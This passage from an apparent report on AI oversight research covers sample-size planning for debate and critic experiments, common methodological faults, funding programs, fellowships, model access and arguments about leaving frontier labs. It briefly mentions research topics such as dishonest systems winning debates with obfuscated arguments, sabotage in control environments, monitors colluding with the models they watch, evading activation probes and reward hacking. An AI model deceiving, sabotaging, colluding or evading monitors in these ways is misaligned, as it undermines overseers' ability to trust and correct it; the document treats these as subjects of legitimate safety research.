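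Before the main test, the researcher runs a pilot on separate problems to check that the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions are more accurate than the unaided judge's verdicts. A small pilot can detect only a large advantage. With 976 answers, the 95% interval for one unaided judge's macro-F1 score in Elasky and colleagues' study was about 3.5 points on either side. With 200 answers, it would be about 8 points on either side, enough to detect an advantage of about 15 points but not one of 3. If the critic has no clear advantage, the pair can still be used to test the prediction that debate won't help.

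Elasky and colleagues' results could not show whether the judge checks the critic's claims or just copies its conclusion, but an extra condition could. The researcher would use the answer key to instruct some critics to support the correct verdict and others to support the wrong one. If the judge follows both kinds of critic about equally often, it is copying.

The experiment is cheap. Elasky and colleagues' single-critique version cost about $21 for the larger Qwen pair. At that rate, 400 answers would cost roughly $9 for each version of the instructions, not counting the original answers or the other conditions.

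### How many judgments the study needs

A sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. When each condition uses different answers, the number of judgments needed per condition is

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

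Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is their difference. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Near 50% accuracy, the part in brackets is about 0.5, so detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 392 judgments per condition. Detecting half that difference, 5 points, takes four times as many, about 1,568. With 100 judgments per condition, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

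Judging the same answers in both conditions reduces these numbers. If the judge is right both times or wrong both times, that answer gives no information about which condition is better. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only the answers on which the two conditions disagree count. If q is the share of such answers, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × q / d²

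| Difference to detect | Different answers in each condition | Same answers, verdicts differ on 30% | Same answers, verdicts differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 per condition | 235 in total | 157 in total |
| 5 points | 1,568 per condition | 941 in total | 627 in total |
| 3 points | 4,356 per condition | 2,613 in total | 1,742 in total |

If verdicts differ between the two conditions on 20% of the 400 answers, the worked design can reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, compares how those 80 answers split between the conditions with the split expected from coin tosses.

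*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models that had answered the same questions on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating sample size. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. Detecting the difference takes 1,028 shared questions. Some popular calculators, including G\*Power, are designed for separate groups and give a figure per group. A user who multiplies that figure by 0.70 to adjust for the correlation gets 515, because the calculation leaves out half of the variation. A study of that size would have only about a 51% chance of detecting the difference. Kotawala's free llm-power software does the paired calculation directly.

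Using the same questions twice is harder with people, because they would remember their first verdict. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people across five conditions, or 40 in each, but this was to test whether the method's effect depended on people's prior beliefs, not to compare accuracy between conditions. With 40 people per condition, they could reliably detect a difference in accuracy between two conditions only if it was at least 31 points. They recruited more people, but even with 92 in the main debate group and 80 in consultancy, the detectable difference was still about 21 points, and they observed a difference of 9.

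Repeated verdicts on the same answer also add less information than verdicts on new answers, because an answer that fools the judge once will probably fool it again. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, four verdicts on each of 100 answers are worth about 160 independent verdicts. Results on questions about the same subject can be correlated too. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that it was too small to separate four of the nine neighboring pairs to the usual standard. After allowing for similarities within subjects, it was too small to separate six of them.

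### Common faults

A model can't serve as a weak judge of a problem if it saw the solution in training. Elasky and colleagues' programming problems came from public contests, so solutions to some were probably online before the models were trained. The critic will seem less useful than it is if the judge remembers a solution, and may seem more useful than it is if only the stronger model remembers it. The best protection is to use problems published after both models were released.

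A second mistake is to have a model label the answers when a similar model is being tested. Any error the two models share then counts as a success. Hidden tests avoid this, but they can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found a test in BigCodeBench that required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible. They used AI models to find such faults and suggest fixes, but rejected any new test that the benchmark's own reference solution failed. As a further check, they compared their findings with ten faults that users had reported publicly, and their reviewers had independently found nine of them.

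Labeling errors can be rare overall and still distort one comparison. Wang and an AI agent read 300 answers that the grading program had marked wrong, 50 from each of six combinations of model and judge. Only 17 were right, but 12 of those came from a single combination, so 24% of its sample was mislabeled. A researcher should read a sample from every condition, including some answers marked right.

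Running many tests also makes false discoveries more likely. If nothing has any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. With five tests, the smallest has to be at or below 0.05/5, the next at or below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. Elasky and colleagues' five main comparisons had p-values of less than 0.001 (twice), 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930. The first three pass, since the third limit is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, but the fourth is above its limit of 0.025 and fails. A study needs about 50% more judgments to keep 80% power for a result that has to meet the strictest of the five limits.

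Trying ten prompts and reporting the best is also multiple testing, even if the paper mentions only one. The researcher should use pilot problems to choose the prompts, and write down the main comparison before the final run. Wang wrote a specification for each stage of the training study and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Wang also listed departures from the plan and a prediction that proved wrong. A hash shows when a plan was written only if other people can date the hash, so it is best to post it publicly before the experiment.

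Finally, researchers often state results from small models too generally. A gain may disappear in a larger model, as happened when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. Conversely, their agents' ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. Results can also differ between models of similar size. Wang's three judges, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, came from different families and differed widely in how many wrong answers they accepted by the end of training. With a small budget, testing a second family may be more informative than doubling the number of questions, and the paper should not have a title broader than the tested models can support.

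### Making the work reusable

The cheapest version of the worked study would use only existing debates. Elasky and colleagues released their prompts, settings and saved outputs, along with scripts that rebuild their tables. A researcher can give the saved debates to a new judge and pay only for its verdicts, as Elasky and colleagues did when they tested a stronger judge. Their software extends code that Samuel Arnesen wrote for earlier debate experiments.

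Researchers have to publish the verdict on every answer if others are to build on their study in this way. Averages don't show how often two conditions disagreed, so nobody can use them to run a paired test or plan the next study's sample size. Carro and colleagues also released their data and code.

Wen and colleagues released an environment in which researchers can compare a new training method with existing ones on the same data. Anyone using it should also run some simple shortcuts that ignore the weak supervisor, such as choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem. If a shortcut scores as well as the new method, the method's score is only weak evidence that it helps with oversight. Wen and colleagues recommend testing promising methods on entirely new datasets, because some shortcuts also worked on their second test set.

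A good benchmark can be a contribution in itself. UK AISI wants a set of questions on which a dishonest system could win a debate by using obfuscated arguments, whose flaw the opponent can't find. Theorists have worked on this problem for years, and such a dataset would let experimenters test the theorists' solutions.

UK AISI also sets requirements for the mock computer systems it wants for control research, and points to ControlArena for examples. The model's legitimate work should be too hard for weaker, more trusted models, since otherwise a developer could use one of those. The sabotage should not require any permission that the work doesn't need, or a monitor could catch it just by flagging that permission. It should also be possible to tell both attackers and defenders what kinds of sabotage to expect. A researcher could check the first two requirements on a draft environment by running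 a weaker model on the task and listing the permissions that honest solutions use.

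## Funding, training and access outside the labs

The computing for a small oversight study can cost less than $100, but the researcher still needs an income for the months it takes. Outside the frontier labs, that income comes mainly from governments, philanthropists and AI companies. Newcomers also need an experienced researcher to supervise them, and supervision may now be harder to find than funding.

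### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by UK AISI, reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. At most 7.5% of all applications were funded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted.

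Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers of the Alignment Project. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing and regular advice from UK AISI's alignment team. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject.

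One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another, the verifier, checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. They resemble the proposer and critic in a debate, but a debate critic tries to win, while LawZero trains its verifier to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden aims. Scientist AI also tracks the source and trustworthiness of its web data, which should help it separate facts from opinions. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though UK AISI had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

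Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They and their colleagues are modeling how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study "memory design", which has no real equivalent among people, because a developer can make an AI system forget. For example, a monitor that forgot each case after judging it might be less able to collude with the model it was watching.

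In February, UK AISI and the government both announced a second round for summer 2026, but it does not appear to have opened. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar program as "unlikely" in 2026. UK AISI still runs the project and expects to offer other academic grants, but Irving and others from the team that ran the first round have left to start Resolution. Their departure may have contributed to the change of plan, although UK AISI gives no reason.

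UK AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller program, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Researchers at eligible universities and nonprofits in any country can apply. The fund focuses on misuse, cyberattacks and the security of AI systems, so it suits control research better than work on debate. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. Small nonprofits may struggle to cover their costs until the money arrives, though universities usually can.

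### One large organization or many small grants

Resolution has since received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the guaranteed part is about three times the Alignment Project's first round. Coefficient Giving made its decision six weeks after the first conversation.

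Resolution argues for concentrating so much money in one place mostly because it would speed up research. It expects advances in one area to solve problems in another, which happens faster when researchers talk every day. If separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is three years away, they will have about six chances to build on one another's work. A large organization can also spread fixed costs, such as security, over many projects.

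The drawback is that teams in one organization with a single chief scientist are more likely to share a mistaken assumption than 60 independent teams are. Resolution tries to reduce this risk by giving its research directors substantial freedom over their own teams and hiring. The guaranteed money also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure that the whole field uses. It has not disclosed the budget's size.

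Little of this money will directly help beginners. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, and acknowledges that its decision not to hire people who need substantial mentoring could reduce opportunities for them. The field is already short of experienced researchers who can help found new organizations, and Resolution will recruit from the same group, which may leave some newcomers without mentors. Resolution has asked for ideas about how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

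### Credits for open-weight models

Researchers who already have a salary may need only computing power. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines, August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Thinking Machines is an AI company that releases its own open-weight models, and the credits pay for Tinker, its model-training service. The maximum is nearly three times what Wen and colleagues spent on models and computing for their nine research agents.

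The suggested topics include reward hacking and attempts by models to game their overseers. Thinking Machines wants to know whether early signs can predict reward hacking before it becomes severe, and whether a model that learns to evade a monitor on one task will do so on others. Both questions suit a researcher with credits, because they require training many models and comparing them at successive stages. But credits for a single service can't pay for human judges, living costs or methods that the service doesn't support.

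### Mentored programs

Most newcomers without a suitable university supervisor have to look for a mentored program. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a directory updated in November, lists the terms of many of these programs. The table includes some of the directory's entries and two programs that Anthropic advertises for experienced people.

| Program | Intended for | Length | Pay |
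|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | People moving into safety research | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing |
| LASR Labs | Small teams working toward a publication | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| Astra Fellowship | People moving into full-time safety work or founding organizations | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | Researchers with their own long-term agenda | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |
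| Anthropic Residency | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers | 6 weeks to 6 months | Equivalent to $350,000–$500,000 a year |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law | 4 months | $100,000–$167,000 |

MATS pays each participant $15,000 over 12 weeks and provides $24,000 for computing. It also houses participants in Berkeley, pays a housing stipend in London and sponsors US visas if necessary. Anthropic's Residency would pay at least $80,000 for 12 weeks, but it is for people with established careers. Anthropic (2026) does not require residents to have a background in machine learning, because it thinks AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* seeks people with a doctorate or equivalent experience who can already work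 legally in the United States.

The Residency builds on the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is for newer researchers. The program's fellows helped produce Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used. They also worked on subliminal learning, in which one model's traits pass to another through apparently unrelated training data.

The cleverhack directory quotes acceptance rates from a May 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong: about 3–10% for selective full-time programs, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for Anthropic Fellows. Anthropic Fellows had just over 2,000 applications, which implies 30 or 40 places. These rates are an outsider's estimates, so they are more useful for comparing programs than for calculating an applicant's chances.

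Applying to several programs improves an applicant's chance of getting an offer. With a 7% chance at each of four programs, the chance of at least one offer would be 25% if the decisions were independent. The actual chance is lower because the programs look for similar qualities, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. Application periods are also short, and some end months before the program starts. MATS closed applications in early September for a program starting on January 19, and AI Safety Camp accepted applications to join its teams only from November 13 to 29.

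SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can start without leaving a job or degree. In its spring 2026 program, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind offered a project on how people and AI systems can identify harmful conversations better together than either could alone. Rohan Gupta, an independent researcher, proposed testing how well models can evade probes of their activations, which matters for any control method that relies on activations. Pivotal runs a full-time fellowship in London.

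People who don't get a place can still find a problem to work on. Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish lists of project ideas. ARENA, a short course in London for engineers moving into alignment research, has put its full curriculum online. But neither a list nor a curriculum provides someone to point out in the first week that an experiment won't answer the researcher's question.

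### Access to models

Researchers outside the labs can pay to use a released model, but they can't see the intermediate stages of its training, such as those in the o3 study, unless the developer shares them.

Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay out of general use for long periods after developers build them. A lab may refuse to share such a model with an outside group that lacks strong security, even if the lab wants the research done. It may also be unable to share the model if someone else has a say in who gets access.

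Security requirements favor large organizations. If a secure facility cost $3 million, Resolution could pay for it with less than 3% of its guaranteed grant, but the facility would cost more than twice as much as the Alignment Project's largest grants. Small groups might share a facility. Resolution would like to share its software for automating research with other organizations, but it isn't sure how to do so while meeting the security requirements for access to frontier models.

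How much a lack of access matters depends on the research question. Released models are enough to test whether a critic helps a weaker judge, but a study of whether the strongest models evade a company's monitors needs those models and monitors. A method that works on released models may also fail on a stronger one that outsiders can't test. Only the developer would then know about the failure, and it might not publish the result.

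Outsiders also depend more than companies do on public places to publish, because a frontier lab can publish on its own website and expect people to read it. In October 2026, arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced the limit, called it a stopgap in response to AI, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Few people doing careful experiments finish more than two papers a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting. The cap is more likely to affect a group that uses AI agents to produce many short papers, or one where a single person submits everyone's work.

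### Money from the companies under study

AI companies pay for much of the research that might reveal problems with their own products. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced that it would give $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, which is roughly a fifth of the fund, or enough for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI says the money increased the number of projects UK AISI could support but did not influence how it chose them.

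This arrangement protects individual decisions because UK AISI had already reviewed the proposals. It does less to prevent long-term dependence. A company can decline to contribute to the next round, and researchers who hope for more funding, credits or a job may avoid questions that would embarrass a company likely to provide them. None of the evidence here shows that this has happened.

Philanthropic money may not be much more independent. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" of it from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become wealthy when Anthropic goes public. Donors who have left a company may let researchers criticize it freely, but how much they can give will still depend partly on how well the frontier labs do. Resolution relies on Coefficient Giving alone and wants to find other funders once it can show results.

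Governments are the main alternative. Bengio (2026) reports in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. But even LawZero has a grant from a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to.

### The case for working inside a lab

Researchers with these skills can often choose between a frontier lab and an outside organization. A lab offers its unreleased models, far more computing power and a view of how training works in practice. OpenAI argues that some alignment research has to be done while building and releasing models, because problems appear there first. Researchers at a lab can also try to get their methods used there, whereas an outsider who develops a better monitor has to persuade a company to adopt it.

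Even critics accept much of this. Resolution's founders considered joining a lab and agree it would have solved their problems with access and security. Bengio grants that people inside the labs have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

Leaving might also make things worse. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may replace them if they stop.

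### The case for staying outside

Resolution thinks the labs' safety work has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of exploratory work and that independent research will matter most if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. Someone who wants to prove theorems about debate therefore gives up less by working outside the labs than someone who studies how frontier models change during training.

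Outsiders can also speak more freely than employees, although some employees do voice alarm publicly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", important staff who stayed publicly endorsed the warning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Employees can therefore state alarming opinions and keep their jobs, but this does not mean they can release the internal evidence behind those opinions.

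Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the end of August to join METR, and wants to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Benton's main worry is that the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and Benton doubts that politicians will act to slow development without that knowledge. This is a case for giving outside organizations inside access, which is harder to arrange than a job at a lab or complete independence.

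### Bengio's call and the replies

On October 8, 2026, Bengio went further and urged people at frontier labs who truly prioritize safety to leave. Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race will happen and focus on making their own part of it as safe as they can. Bengio wants to recruit those who stay, without condemning them, and writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

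The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* opposes the broader strategy behind such calls. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that the only ethical course is for people, companies and countries to stop building dangerous AI whether or not others do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his argument before disputing it. Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, he argues, survival may depend on how seriously the leading companies take alignment, and persuading all their safety-minded staff to leave would ruin that fallback.

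Mowshowitz thinks the likely failure of a pause is Alexander's strongest point, but rejects the conclusion about resignations. It makes sense for the world as a whole to prepare for both outcomes, but that doesn't mean every person or group has to. Mowshowitz also expects reasonable forms of protest to help somewhat even if no pause happens. Resignations that emptied the most careful company of safety researchers might do harm, but a few well-publicized ones are a different case.

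Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticizes the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes it as a plan for careful companies to race to build a lead, stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use that lead to make it safe. He objects that any company that believes it is one of the good ones can justify racing this way, even one its rivals consider reckless. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

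Alexander's objection applies less directly to Bengio than to the position the essay defines. That position includes no plan for what to do if the race continues, whereas Bengio is trying to build a safer kind of AI in the meantime. His call therefore depends partly on whether LawZero and other outside groups can use the people who leave. A theorist could start work at once. An expert in monitoring unreleased models would lose access to them on leaving, and would be most useful at an organization such as METR that can negotiate some access.

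Researchers can't observe what a company would have done if someone who left had stayed, so neither side can settle the question by counting resignations. Some people can avoid a permanent choice by taking a temporary position such as Anthropic's Residency, which lasts at most six months, gives residents access to frontier models, and aims to prepare them for full-time AI research at Anthropic or elsewhere.
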